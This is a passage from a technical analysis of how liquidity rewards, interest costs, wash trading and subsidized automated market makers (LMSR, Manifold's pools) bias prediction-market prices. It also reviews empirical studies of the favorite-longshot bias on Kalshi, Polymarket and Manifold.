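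The tick alone does not put a bid in the book. Nobody who knows that the contract is worth 0.3 cents would pay 1 cent for it, so without a subsidy the book might have asks and no bids. There would be no midpoint to record. (A researcher who counts the missing bid as zero would get 0.5 cents if the lowest ask is 1 cent.)

Liquidity rewards can make the missing bid worth posting if makers must quote both sides to earn them. Polymarket and Gemini have this requirement at these prices. A bid for 1,000 contracts at 1 cent costs $10, and the contracts are worth $3 on average, so the maker loses $7 on average if someone fills the whole bid. A maker who collects all of a $100 daily reward pool earns $7 in under two hours.

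Kalshi's program can also pay for such a bid, even though it does not require each maker to quote both sides.

A bid of 1 cent for a contract worth 0.3 cents can stay in the book for a long time. Selling at that price ties up 99 cents for an expected gain of 0.7 cents, and most people have better uses for their money.

### Which side the reward pays for

The same rule can also push a price down. Suppose the true probability is 1% and the midpoint is 3 cents. To qualify for rewards, a maker bids 2 cents for 200 contracts, which ties up $4, and offers 200 at 4 cents, which ties up $192.

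If someone fills the bid, the maker pays $4 for contracts worth $2. If someone fills the offer, the maker sells contracts worth $2 for $8, an expected gain of $6. A maker with plenty of spare cash would post the offer without a reward, so the reward's effect is to add the bid, which holds the price up.

For a maker with little cash, however, the offer is a bad deal without the reward. It ties up $192 for a year for an expected gain of $6, when the same money would earn $7.68 at 4% interest. The offer could also lose the full $192, while the bid could lose only $4. The bid therefore adds little to this maker's costs, and the maker posts the offer to earn the reward. If the new offer is lower than the existing ones, the midpoint falls.

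Polymarket's formula strengthens whichever effect applies. When the price is near 0 or 1, it counts only a maker's smaller side, so the maker can earn more only by adding orders on the side they were reluctant to post. Once orders meet Gemini's minimum sizes, its formula instead favors the side that is cheaper to post, which is the bid when the price is near 0.

We therefore can't tell from theory whether these rewards make longshots too expensive or too cheap. That depends on whether makers are more reluctant to overpay for longshots or to tie up cash selling them, which may differ between a trading firm and an individual with a few hundred dollars.

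### Money tied up until the outcome

Tied-up money can also keep a price wrong without any liquidity rewards. Let π be the true probability of the event, q the price of Yes, and r the interest a trader could earn elsewhere before the contract pays out. Selling Yes at q amounts to buying No for 1 − q. The No contract pays $1 with probability 1 − π, so the trader breaks even when

(1 − q) × (1 + r) = 1 − π, or q = 1 − (1 − π)/(1 + r).

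If an event has a true probability of 1% and is a year away, and r is 4%, the result is 1 − 0.99/1.04, or 4.8 cents. At any lower price, a trader who knows the true probability would rather earn interest than sell.

The price can stay below 4.8 cents. A buyer of Yes who also wants a 4% return breaks even at π/(1 + r), or 0.96 cents. Between 0.96 and 4.8 cents, someone who knows π has no reason to buy or sell. Other traders, such as fans of a long-shot candidate or makers who are paid to bid, determine where the price settles in that range.

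If makers have no other costs and quote their break-even prices on both sides, the midpoint is 2.9 cents. The table gives these prices for a 1% event at different times before payout, with interest at 4% a year.

| Time until payout | Buyer breaks even at | Seller breaks even at | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.00¢ | 1.07¢ | 1.04¢ |
| 1 month | 1.00¢ | 1.32¢ | 1.16¢ |
| 6 months | 0.98¢ | 2.92¢ | 1.95¢ |
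| 1 year | 0.96¢ | 4.81¢ | 2.88¢ |
| 2 years | 0.92¢ | 8.47¢ | 4.70¢ |

Traders can sell before the outcome, but this does not remove the problem, because the next buyer also has to wait. Even if an event's probability stayed at 1%, its price would drift down month after month, and a forecaster could mistake that drift for news.

For an event a year away with a 50% chance, the break-even prices are 48.1 and 51.9 cents, and the midpoint is exactly 50. For a 99% event, they are 95.2 and 99.0 cents, with a midpoint of 97.1. Interest alone produces a favorite–longshot bias, even when nobody misjudges the odds.

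The problem arises because a pair of Yes and No contracts costs $1 today and pays $1 in a year, so the two holders together give up 4 cents of interest. If Yes traded at its true price of 1 cent, the No holder would lose 3.96 cents of that interest and the Yes holder only 0.04 cents. At 4.8 cents, the Yes holder covers the full 4 cents by overpaying for the contract.

A holding reward replaces the missing interest. If the exchange pays a rate h on the money in both Yes and No positions, the seller's break-even price becomes

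q = 1 − (1 − π)/(1 + r − h).

When h equals r, this is π. The buyer's break-even price is also π, so the range narrows to a single price and the error disappears. A subsidy can therefore correct a price as well as distort it.

Kalshi's March 2026 rate of 3.5% would lower the seller's break-even price in the one-year example from 4.81 to 1.49 cents. Because Kalshi paid the same rate on cash, a trader with money already on the exchange gave up no interest by opening a position. Polymarket's 4% applied only to selected long-running markets, so two equally unlikely events could have different prices because only one of their markets qualified.

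The correction also depends on what traders could earn elsewhere. With a 4% holding reward, a fund that can make 8% on its money still has to sell the 1% contract at 4.8 cents to break even. If other safe investments pay only 3%, the same reward exceeds that return, and a trader could sell the contract for nothing and still break even. The price could then fall below the true probability.

Liquidity rewards do not solve this problem, because they stop once an order trades. A maker who sells a longshot may earn rewards for the hour the order waits in the book and then have to hold the position for a year.

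### Rewards for staying near the current price

When an exchange scores orders by their distance from the midpoint, as Polymarket and Gemini do, makers earn more by placing orders close to the current price. For example, a Polymarket contract might have a bid at 3 cents, an ask at 5 cents, and a maximum qualifying distance of 3 cents, while a maker who has studied the question thinks the contract is worth 1 cent.

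A bid at 1 cent earns no reward, and a bid at 3 cents earns four times as much per contract as one at 2 cents. To get a good share of the reward, the maker has to bid 3 cents, three times what it thinks the contract is worth. Someone with no opinion about the event can earn the same reward by copying the current quotes.

If many makers do that, the price becomes harder to move. Suppose rewards attract bids for 10,000 contracts at 3 cents and offers for 10,000 at 5 cents. A trader who knows the true value is 1 cent can sell into all the bids, tying up $9,700 for an expected profit of $200. That return of about 2.1% is excellent over a week but poor over a year, so the price on a long-running market may well stay where it is.

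Now suppose the true value is 7 cents. Buying all the offers costs $500 and also has an expected profit of $200, a return of 40%. Someone will probably buy, even if the outcome is a year away. The scoring rule favors the current price whether it is too high or too low, but near 0, prices that are too low are much cheaper to correct. Near 1, prices that are too high are much cheaper to correct, and prices that are too low tend to persist.

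More orders in the book can also make the price more accurate. With only 100 contracts bid at 3 cents, the informed seller could make just $2, which is hardly worth the time spent reading the news. A subsidy that attracts more orders increases the reward for research, and the effect should be strongest when the outcome is near and interest hardly matters.

### How Polymarket's makers behave

In the master's thesis *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets* (Technical University of Munich), Singh (2025) studied makers on Polymarket across 3,100 markets with order books and more than 1.2 million transactions. Singh counted an account as a maker only if it was active in at least five markets and had at least two buy orders and two sell orders filled in each. Nearly 800 accounts qualified.

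Polymarket paid about $9.3 million in liquidity rewards between November 2023 and July 2025. Weekly rewards peaked at $242,400 in late 2024, around the US presidential election. One account received over $1 million. The top five accounts received 22% of the total, and more than 46,000 others shared the rest, an average of roughly $155 each.

Singh estimated spreads by pairing each maker's purchases with its sales in the same hour. The average gap across about 59,000 pairs was 2.3 cents. The typical 3-cent limit for rewards applies to each side of the midpoint separately, so a maker could quote almost 6 cents wide and still qualify, though Singh notes only that the 2.3-cent gap is within 3 cents. Quotes 2.3 cents apart are about 1.15 cents from the midpoint, where they score much higher than quotes near the limit. Makers seeking rewards would quote this close, but competition for trades could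 also explain it, and the thesis doesn't compare these markets with unrewarded ones.

Most makers seemed to make money even without the rewards. Of the 787 makers, 76% profited from buying low and selling high, as did 70% of maker-market pairs. (Singh's text swaps the two percentages; the figures here follow the counts in the chart.) Their spreads therefore seem to have covered their costs already, which would make the rewards extra income.

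These profits are probably overstated for contracts priced near 0 or 1. Singh valued a maker's remaining open position at the price of the maker's last trade. A maker who bought 1,000 contracts at 2 cents and never sold them would show no loss, even if they expired worthless. A maker who sold 1,000 longshot contracts at 4 cents would also show no loss, even if the event happened and cost the maker $960.

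The thesis shows that some makers both buy and sell at very low prices. In the summer of 2024, one of them repeatedly bought and sold two contracts at prices between about 0.5 and 2.5 cents, which would not have been possible with a one-cent tick.

Singh could not test whether rewards shifted midpoints, because Polymarket's payment records do not show which market a reward came from and the thesis data covered only completed trades. A proper test would need order-book data from before and after a market's reward started or ended, and the same data for similar markets whose rewards did not change.

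### Trading only to earn a reward

Payments for trading volume create a different problem, because people can trade with themselves. In their August 2026 advisory, Letter No. 26-23, CFTC staff warned that steep volume tiers and threshold bonuses can lead participants to "trade solely to reach volume targets" (quoted in O'Boyle, 2026, *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’*).

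The letter is guidance and creates no new obligations, according to *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* (Chmiel, 2026). In it, the staff suggest that exchanges look closely at trading that clusters near reward thresholds. Larsen and colleagues report that the staff also objected to paying participants more than a program reasonably needs to achieve its aim. In the break-even formula, that would be a reward larger than the maker's expected loss and inventory cost combined.

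An ordinary rebate gives little reason for wash trading, because it returns only part of the fee. Suppose someone trades 1,000 election contracts on Polymarket at 50 cents between two of their own accounts. The taker account pays a $12.50 fee. If the maker account is in Tier 4, it gets back about $1.88, so the trader loses more than $10.

Volume thresholds for rebates can make sham trades profitable. Suppose a maker's orders generate $20,000 a month in taker fees, and the next tier would raise its rebate by 5 percentage points. Reaching that tier would be worth $1,000 a month, so the maker could spend several hundred dollars on fees for sham trades and still profit. Polymarket sets such a threshold by requiring a minimum volume for its standard maker rebates.

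Sham trades between two accounts with the same owner can leave the midpoint unchanged. If the accounts trade at the existing quotes and leave the other orders alone, the book looks the same afterward. The last traded price is easier to distort. Suppose a contract worth 2 cents has a bid at 1 cent and an ask at 14. One account offers contracts at 12 cents and the other immediately buys them. One account's gain offsets the other's loss, so the price hardly matters to the owner. Once the offer is gone, the spread is again 13 cents, which is wide enough for Polymarket to display the last trade. It therefore shows a 12% chance, while the midpoint is 7.5 cents.

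Sham volume can also mislead researchers who, like Levy, use volume to choose their data. High volume usually suggests that many people have helped set the price, but two accounts can produce the same volume by trading with each other to collect a volume reward, even if their owners have no opinion about the event.

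## How a subsidized automated market maker shifts the price

An automated market maker quotes a price as soon as its sponsor opens the market, whereas an empty order book has no midpoint. The sponsor has to choose that first price, and the choice can keep influencing the market after better-informed traders arrive.

Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). The survey describes an automated market maker as worth its cost while traders are scarce. Once there are enough traders, they can quote prices to each other without a sponsor. Manifold, whose questions often attract only a few traders, still uses an automated market maker.

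### How the LMSR sets a price

The LMSR keeps a running count of the Yes contracts (q_Y) and No contracts (q_N) it has sold. Each trader pays the amount by which the trade increases the cost function

C = b × ln(e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b)).

The price of a very small purchase of Yes is

p = e^(q_Y/b) / (e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b)).

The log-odds of this price are (q_Y − q_N)/b. If b is 100, buying 100 Yes contracts raises the log-odds by 1, whatever the starting price. If the price starts at 50%, the purchase costs $62.01 and raises it to 73.1%. If it starts at 1%, the purchase costs $1.70 and raises it to 2.7%. Bringing the price back down to 1% requires buying 100 No contracts for about $98, so here too it costs much less to push a longshot's price up than down.

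If the event happens after that first purchase, the program pays out $100 on contracts it sold for $62.01, and the sponsor loses $37.99. In general, the sponsor loses b × ln(final price/opening price) if the event happens, and the same formula with No prices applies if it doesn't. From a 50% opening, the loss cannot exceed b × ln 2, or $69.31 when b is 100. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) showed that this loss depends only on the first and last prices, however many trades come between them.

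Hanson also showed that a sponsor minimizes its expected cost by opening at its own belief. Suppose b is 100, the sponsor correctly thinks an event has a 2% chance, and traders learn the outcome before the market closes. Opening at 2% costs the sponsor $9.80 on average, while opening at 50% costs $69.31. The extra $59.51 pays traders for information the sponsor already had. But opening at 2% has a larger worst-case loss, $391 if the event happens, so a sponsor with a fixed budget might still prefer 50%.

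### Three sources of error

Dudík and colleagues divide the gap between the true probability and the current price into three parts.

- Sampling error is the gap between the true probability and the price at which traders would settle if they traded only with each other. It arises because their information is imperfect.
- Market-maker bias is the gap between that price and the one at which the same traders settle when they trade with the program.
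- Convergence error is the gap between that settled price and the current price, because trading is still going on.

For example, an event might have a 2% chance. Traders would settle at 3% among themselves and at 4% with the program, but the price is currently 7%. The three errors are 1, 1 and 3 percentage points. In other cases, errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel out.

Sampling error shrinks as more traders arrive, provided their mistakes are independent and average out. Quadrupling the number of traders typically halves it. Extra traders don't help if they have all read the same misleading article. The sponsor's choice of b affects the other two errors.

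### The pull toward the opening price

To calculate the bias, Dudík and colleagues use a model of traders from *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014). Each trader has a fixed belief and a fixed risk tolerance, measured in dollars. A trader with a tolerance of $100 would be roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50.

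In the two-outcome case, a trader with risk tolerance T keeps trading until

Yes contracts held = T × (log-odds of the trader's belief − log-odds of the price).

A negative number represents No contracts. If the price is 2.8%, a trader with a risk tolerance of $100 who believes the probability is 2% wants about 35 No contracts. The expected profit from buying more would not justify the risk.

Let S be the sum of all the traders' tolerances. Together they want to hold S × (traders' log-odds − price log-odds), where the traders' log-odds are an average weighted by tolerance. The program has sold b × (price log-odds − opening log-odds). These two amounts must be equal, because the program is the other side of every trade. Solving for the price gives

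price log-odds = (S × traders' log-odds + b × opening log-odds)/(S + b).

The market maker therefore acts like one more trader, with a risk tolerance of b, whose belief stays fixed at the opening price. Without it, the average would include only the traders' beliefs. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) derives that case and describes the result as essentially a geometric mean of beliefs.

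The table shows where the price settles in a market that opens at 50%.

| Traders' consensus | Price if b = 0.1S | Price if b = 0.5S | Price if b = S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.9% | 43.3% | 44.9% |
| 18% | 20.1% | 26.7% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.0% | 3.1% |

In the 2% row, the price stays above 2% even though every trader agrees that the chance is 2%. For favorites, the price stays below the consensus, so with b = 0.1S, a 98% consensus produces a price of 97.2%. Opening the market at 50% therefore creates a favorite–longshot bias in the price even when the traders have no such bias.

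For a small b, the error is approximately

−(b/S) × p × (1 − p) × log-odds of p,

where p is the consensus. This is the two-outcome version of a general result in Dudík and colleagues, who found that the bias grows in proportion to b. In percentage points, it peaks near 18% and 82%, at about 0.22 × b/S. As a share of the price, it keeps growing toward 0. With b = 0.1S, the price is 12% too high when the consensus is 18%, 41% too high at 2%, and 87% too high at 0.1%.

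The error's direction depends on the sponsor's opening price. With b = 0.5S and a 2% consensus, as before, a market that opens at 5% settles at 2.7% instead of 6.9%. If it opens at 0.5%, it settles at 1.3%, which is too low. To correct these prices, a researcher would need to know each market's opening price as well as its b.

### Choosing b

A sponsor could reduce the bias by making b very small, but then each trade moves the price a long way, and the market can take many trades to settle even when everyone agrees.

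Suppose ten traders, each with a tolerance of $100, all believe that an event has a 2% chance. The market has a b of 100 and opens at 50%. The first trader moves the price to 12.5%, the second to 5.1% and the third to 3.2%. After all ten have traded once, the price is 2.0% and the opening price has almost no influence on it.

But the first trader now holds about 195 No contracts, which carry risk but no expected profit at a price of 2%. If that trader returns and sells half of them, the price rises back to 5.1%. Other traders then adjust their positions, and the price eventually settles at 2.8%. The movement back toward the opening price therefore depends on traders returning to trade again. If everyone bets once and leaves, the latest traders have the most influence on the price.

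Dudík and colleagues calculated how quickly these adjustments shrink when a randomly chosen trader acts in each round. If b is small and traders are equally risk-tolerant, each trade removes, on average, a fraction of roughly b/S of the remaining price error. The error halves about every 7 trades at b = 0.1S and about every 69 trades at b = 0.01S.

A simulation with ten traders and five possible outcomes tested the theory. One outcome had a 92% chance and the others 2% each. The traders' beliefs varied randomly around the true probabilities, and the results were averages over 20 trading sequences. A larger b gave a smaller combined bias and convergence error when trading stopped early, but a smaller b reduced it more after many trades. The formula for the bias was fairly accurate even at moderate values of b.

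The simulation compares prices with the level at which the traders would settle among themselves, so it leaves out sampling error. That error would be large here, because the standard deviation of the traders' beliefs was 5 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of almost 150. Averaging ten such beliefs still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, or a factor of five. With traders this poorly informed, fine-tuning b would do little to improve the market's accuracy.

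The paper's practical rule is to set b in proportion to the cash traders are willing to spend. If a sponsor uses the same b everywhere, obscure questions have the largest bias. With a b of 100, an opening price of 50% and a trader consensus of 2%, the market settles at 6.9% if traders have a combined tolerance of $200, 2.8% if they have $1,000, and 2.1% if they have $10,000.

Choosing b is hard because the sponsor must do it before knowing who will trade. Li and Vaughan write in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* that people who run markets regard this choice as a "black art".

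*Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) tested the LMSR with human traders. Participants watched a point move randomly on a screen and traded contracts that depended on its path. They also traded with a Bayesian market maker, which treats each trade as evidence about the contract's value. At comparable liquidity, the Bayesian market maker had steadier prices and a lower expected loss, but no limit on how much it could lose. The experiment also showed a trade-off between reacting quickly to sudden news and settling down when nothing has changed.

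For a question with several possible outcomes, such as an election with five candidates, the sponsor can run one joint LMSR or a separate yes/no LMSR for each candidate. With no contracts sold, the joint market opens with each candidate at 20%, while the separate markets open at 50% each, for a total of 250%. Dudík and colleagues found that for the same b, the separate markets have between one and two times the bias of the joint market. Matching the bias of a joint market with a b of 100 therefore requires a b of between 50 and 100 in the separate markets, which raises the sponsor's maximum loss from $161 to between $173 and $347.

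### When traders do not fit the model

Risk-averse traders keep the price closer to its opening value because they stop trading before it reaches their own beliefs. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents trading through an LMSR, describes the opposite case, in which a trader who is indifferent to risk and considers only the current round moves the price all the way to their own belief. From the first trade on, the price always equals the last trader's belief, so neither the opening price nor other traders' opinions affect it.

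Real traders also learn from the price. Abernethy and colleagues consider traders who each have a private sample of evidence and treat the current price as a summary of everyone else's evidence. The final price is then a simple average of the opening price and the traders' individual estimates. If the market opens at 50% and the traders' estimates average 2%, the price ends at 6.4% with ten traders and 2.5% with a hundred.

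In this version, the pull comes from traders treating the opening price as evidence, not from b or risk aversion. Traders who knew that the sponsor picked 50% arbitrarily could ignore it, and the bias would disappear. Abernethy and colleagues also cite Ostrovsky's theoretical result that a market with strategic traders, who plan ahead, fully incorporates their information.

Traders' limited budgets can make the pull stronger. In an LMSR with a b of 100, moving the price from 50% to 2% costs $322 in No contracts. If the traders who know the right answer have only $200 between them, they can't push the price below 6.8%, no matter how much risk they are willing to take. Abernethy and colleagues show that this problem should shrink across many markets, since well-informed traders can expect their budgets to grow. That doesn't help a new site whose traders all start with the same small balance.

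The interest that traders give up also affects the final price. For a 2% event a year away, with interest at 4%, a seller breaks even at 5.8 cents and a buyer at 1.9 cents. The market maker's opening price determines where in that range the price stops. If it opens at 50%, traders who don't mind risk sell until the price reaches 5.8%, and if it opens at 1%, they buy until it reaches 1.9%. A long-running market can therefore end up far from the true probability even with a tiny b and plenty of wealthy traders.

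### Programs that adapt to trading volume

In 2010, Othman and colleagues proposed a market maker that avoids having to choose b in advance. It uses the LMSR's cost function, but sets b to a fixed fraction α of all the contracts sold so far. Early trades move the price a lot, and later ones move it less. (The formula printed in Li and Vaughan omits α from the definition of b. The calculations here include it, which keeps the Yes and No prices from adding up to less than $1.)

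Traders can only buy from this program, so anyone who wants to sell Yes has to buy No instead. The two prices add up to more than $1, and the excess works like a spread. If α is 0.05 and the midpoint is 50%, Yes and No each cost 53.5 cents, so buying No amounts to selling Yes for 46.5 cents. At a midpoint of 2%, the program sells Yes for 2.5 cents and effectively buys it for 1.5 cents.

People whose beliefs fall between those two prices have no reason to trade. Li and Vaughan treat the size of this range as a measure of the information the market loses, and show that designers can trade it off against the sponsor's profit. When the price is near 2%, the range is only 1 cent wide, but the higher price is about 1.6 times the lower one.

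This design also pulls the midpoint toward 50%, because the midpoint depends on the difference between Yes and No sales relative to total sales. Suppose traders have bought 500 Yes and 740 No contracts, which puts the midpoint at 2%. If other traders then buy 500 of each, the difference stays the same but the total grows, so the midpoint rises to 10.5%. Informed traders would have to buy more No contracts to push it back down.

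### Manifold's pools

*Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) describes the LMSR as less suitable for consumer sites and says Manifold and similar platforms use constant-product designs because users find them easier to understand. In these designs, the market maker holds a pool of Yes and No contracts and prices them by how many of each are left. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the general form, which allows a trade only if it leaves a chosen function of the two holdings unchanged.

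For yes/no markets created after March 15, 2022, Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* specifies a weighted version. If the pool holds Y Yes contracts and N No contracts, the program keeps

Y^w × N^(1 − w)

constant, where w is the opening probability chosen by the market's creator. The price of Yes is wN/(wN + (1 − w)Y). A pool that starts with equal numbers of Yes and No therefore opens at w.

Suppose a market opens at 50% with 100 Yes and 100 No contracts in its pool, and someone bets 50 mana, Manifold's play money, on Yes. The program creates 50 new contracts of each kind. The new No contracts go into the pool, which then holds 150 No contracts. To keep the product of the two counts at 10,000, the pool must retain 66.7 of the 150 Yes contracts, so the trader receives the other 83.3. The price rises to 69.2%.

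Manifold's pool also pulls the price toward the opening. With the same risk-averse traders as before, a 50% opening, a 2% consensus, and the same maximum loss for both market makers, the pool settles at 2.9% where an LMSR settles at 2.8%, and at 6.5% where the LMSR settles at 6.9%. For a given budget, the choice of formula matters much less than the size of the subsidy relative to the traders' risk tolerance.

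Creators can reduce the pull by opening the market near the right answer. They also have a financial reason to do so. Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?* explains that the cost they pay to create a market subsidizes the pool, and that creators get less of it back the more correct the market is at resolution. Ignoring fees and later subsidies, a pool of 100 mana that opened at 50% returns 33 mana if the price is 90% when the event happens, and 14 mana if it is 98%.

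Anyone can add a subsidy later, and its effect depends on when they add it. Manifold's weighted formula lets new money enter at the current price. In LMSR terms, this is equivalent to adding another trader whose probability estimate equals the price at that time.

For example, a market with S = 1,000, an initial b of 100 and an opening price of 50% might settle at 2.8%. If a sponsor then adds 400 to b, the price stays at 2.8%, whereas it would have settled at 6.9% if b had included that money from the start. If news later convinces the traders that the chance is 20%, the price rises to only 13.4%, compared with 22.1% without the extra subsidy. A late subsidy holds the price near its level when the money arrived, which is useful if that level was right but makes the price less accurate once the facts change.

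Manifold no longer lets sponsors withdraw these subsidies, and it adds new ones gradually and at random times. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, people used to subsidize a market, bet in it, and then take the subsidy back to make their profits look better.

### How accurate Manifold's prices are

The forum post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compared prices with outcomes across Manifold's resolved yes/no markets, using the price from three days after each market opened, halfway through, and three days before it resolved. On average, prices were above the share of events that happened by about 8 percentage points early on, 6 points at the halfway mark, and 1 point near the end.

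Early prices were also clustered around 50%, while only about 36% of all the markets resolved Yes. The gap shrank as trading continued, which is consistent with a pull toward the 50% opening. Something else must also have raised the prices, because that pull should make prices above 50% too low, and the post found that early prices were too high across the whole range. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an essay critical of the site, likewise describes a clear bias toward predicting that things will happen when they don't.

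Part of the gap may come from how the post selected its markets. It dropped those that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, about a third of the total. A question like "Will this happen by December?" can resolve Yes at any moment but usually resolves No only at the deadline, so dropping short markets would remove more Yes outcomes than No outcomes and make the remaining prices look too high. The post's figures are at best suggestive, because its filters used information from after the forecast date. The author decided to withdraw the post to draft after a commenter pointed this out.

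New Year's resolutions are probably also part of the explanation. The sample included 6,082 markets tagged as 2024 resolutions, of which 16.3% resolved Yes. Their early prices were less accurate than a constant forecast of 16.3%, and had the same Brier score as a constant forecast of about 36%. People may well be optimistic about their own resolutions, and the market maker lowers the price only when someone bets against them.

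The post also sorted markets by trading volume and gave each group a skill score, where 1 means perfect forecasts and 0 means doing no better than always forecasting the group's average Yes rate. Markets with little volume scored only slightly above 0. Accuracy improved as volume rose from 100 to 10,000 mana, with most of the gain coming below 1,000, and then leveled off or got worse. Early prices on questions about a year from resolution contained almost no information beyond the average Yes rate. For the 4,215 markets tagged "AI", the score was 0.17 three days after opening, 0.31 halfway through and 0.64 three days before resolution.

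These results fit the model's prediction that prices need enough trading to move away from their opening level, but volume is not the same as b, since a market's pool can be large or small however much it trades. The post did not sort markets by pool size or opening probability, so it can't separate the effect of the subsidy from that of a lack of informed traders. Comparing similar questions whose creators chose different opening probabilities is one way to do this. If two such questions opened at 20% and 60%, and their prices still differed after plenty of trading in both, the opening would be a likely cause.

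## How far prices near 0 and 1 miss, and how much subsidies explain

Researchers can compare millions of trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with the outcomes. They measure pricing errors in two ways, which can give very different impressions when prices are near 0.

The error in a price can be measured as the gap, in percentage points, between the price and the share of contracts that pay off, or as the return on each dollar spent. If contracts at 1 cent pay off 0.8% of the time, the gap is 0.2 points and buyers lose 20% of their money. At 10 cents, buyers lose only 2% with the same gap. So buyers of longshots can lose a large percentage of their money when prices are wrong by a fraction of a cent.

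### Kalshi

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied Kalshi trades from the exchange's start in 2021 to April 2025. They kept the 46,282 contracts that had at least $1,000 of trading, a final spread of at most 20 cents, and a market that stayed open for at least a day. For each contract, they recorded the last trade before the market closed and, where possible, the last trade at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. This produced 156,986 trades, or 313,972 prices counting both the Yes and No sides. About two-thirds of these prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

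People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. A straight line fitted to the Yes prices and outcomes values a 5-cent contract at about 3.4 cents and a 95-cent contract at about 96.5. (The line can't be right at the very bottom, where it implies that a 1-cent contract loses 1.7 cents.)

Kalshi's data identify the maker in each trade. Takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%. These averages weight every contract equally, so cheap contracts dominate them. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%, but makers who bought longshots lost money, as takers did. The spread alone can't explain the makers' losses on longshots, because if longshots were fairly priced at the midpoint, makers would profit by buying at the bid while takers would lose by buying at the ask.

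The bias was smaller in heavily traded contracts but did not disappear. Bürgi and colleagues sorted closing prices into five groups by trading volume. They estimated from fitted lines that a 5-cent contract was about 2.2 cents too expensive in the least-traded group and 1.5 cents in the most-traded group. The bias also appeared in every year from 2021 to 2025, though it was weaker in 2025.

To explain why makers lose on longshots, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which people disagree about an event and choose whether to make or take. The average belief in the model is

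true probability + β × (50% − true probability),

so a larger β pulls beliefs further toward 50%. The versions that fitted best had a β between 0.06 and 0.12. With a β of 0.09, the average person thinks that a 2% event has a 6.3% chance. With a β of zero, the model predicts that makers earn their best returns on the cheapest contracts, which is the opposite of what happened.

The model leaves out Kalshi's one-cent tick, which kept even nearly worthless contracts from trading below 1 cent during the sample period. Some of what the model attributes to misjudged probabilities may therefore come from the tick.

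### Polymarket

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. Excluding unresolved markets and buyers whose trading pattern suggested wash trading left 561 million purchases worth $22.5 billion. The paper classifies purchases below 10 cents as longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favorites. It calculates returns as if buyers held their contracts until the outcome, and excludes fees and liquidity rewards.

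Polymarket groups related contracts into events. A presidential election, for example, is one event with a separate contract for each candidate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe averaged the same purchases in three ways. In the table, a positive error means contracts paid off more often than their prices implied, so the prices were too low.

| What counts equally | Longshot return | 95% interval | Longshot error | Favorite return |
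|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points | +0.39% |

The longshot return changes sign because some events contain far more contracts than others. If each contract counts equally, an election with 30 candidates has 30 times the weight of an event with one contract. The 1,836 events with at least 26 contracts supplied 15% of the contracts with longshot purchases but less than 1% of the events. Longshots in those large events lost 34%, averaged by contract. Giving each event the same weight almost removes them from the average, and this reweighting of events raises the overall return from −6.3% to +4.0%. (How purchases are weighted within an event accounts for the remaining 0.1 points.)

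Weighting by dollars has the opposite effect, because people spent more on longshots in events where longshots did badly. The large events accounted for 22% of longshot spending. The dollar-weighted loss is also uncertain, because a 5-cent contract that wins returns 1,900%, so a few winners can change the result.

The contract-weighted loss depends heavily on which purchases are included. It is 0.5% for purchases below 5 cents but 14.9% for purchases below 20 cents. The loss of 6.3% became a gain of 30.7% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only markets scheduled to close at least 90 days before their data ended, which reduces the influence of recent markets that happened to resolve quickly. The dollar-weighted return stayed negative in all of these checks, with losses between 9% and 30%.

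In the table's middle row, longshots paid off slightly more often than their prices implied but still lost money. Both can be true because returns divide the error by the price, so a small error on a cheap contract can outweigh a larger error on a more expensive one. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and is worth 0.5 cents, while another costs 8 cents and is worth 9.5. The errors are −0.5 and +1.5 points, which average +0.5, but the returns are −50% and +19%, which average about −16%.

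Anyone who reads prices as probabilities should therefore look at the error in percentage points, which is about a quarter of a point in all three rows. That can still be large relative to the price. Weighted by the number of contracts bought, the average longshot cost 1.17 cents and was worth 0.94 cents, an error of 0.22 in log-odds.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026), which weighted 35 million trades in resolved markets equally, also found that contracts priced below 10 cents lost money. The average loss was 0.23 cents per contract, only about 4% of the average price of 5.2 cents. Contracts priced above 90 cents gained an average of 0.56 cents each.

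Measured in points, the largest errors are at mid-range prices rather than near 0 or 1. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, who weighted each contract equally, found prices about 5.9 points too high at 35 to 40 cents and 7.3 points too low at 60 to 65 cents. Qin and Yang, who weighted by trade, found an error of only 0.05 points between 30 and 40 cents. The two datasets overlap heavily, so most of the difference probably comes from contracts with few trades, which barely affect a trade-weighted average. A benchmark that weights obscure and popular questions equally may therefore contain much larger price errors than that average suggests.

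The longshot results also differ by subject:

| Category | Longshot return, by contract | Longshot return, by dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% |
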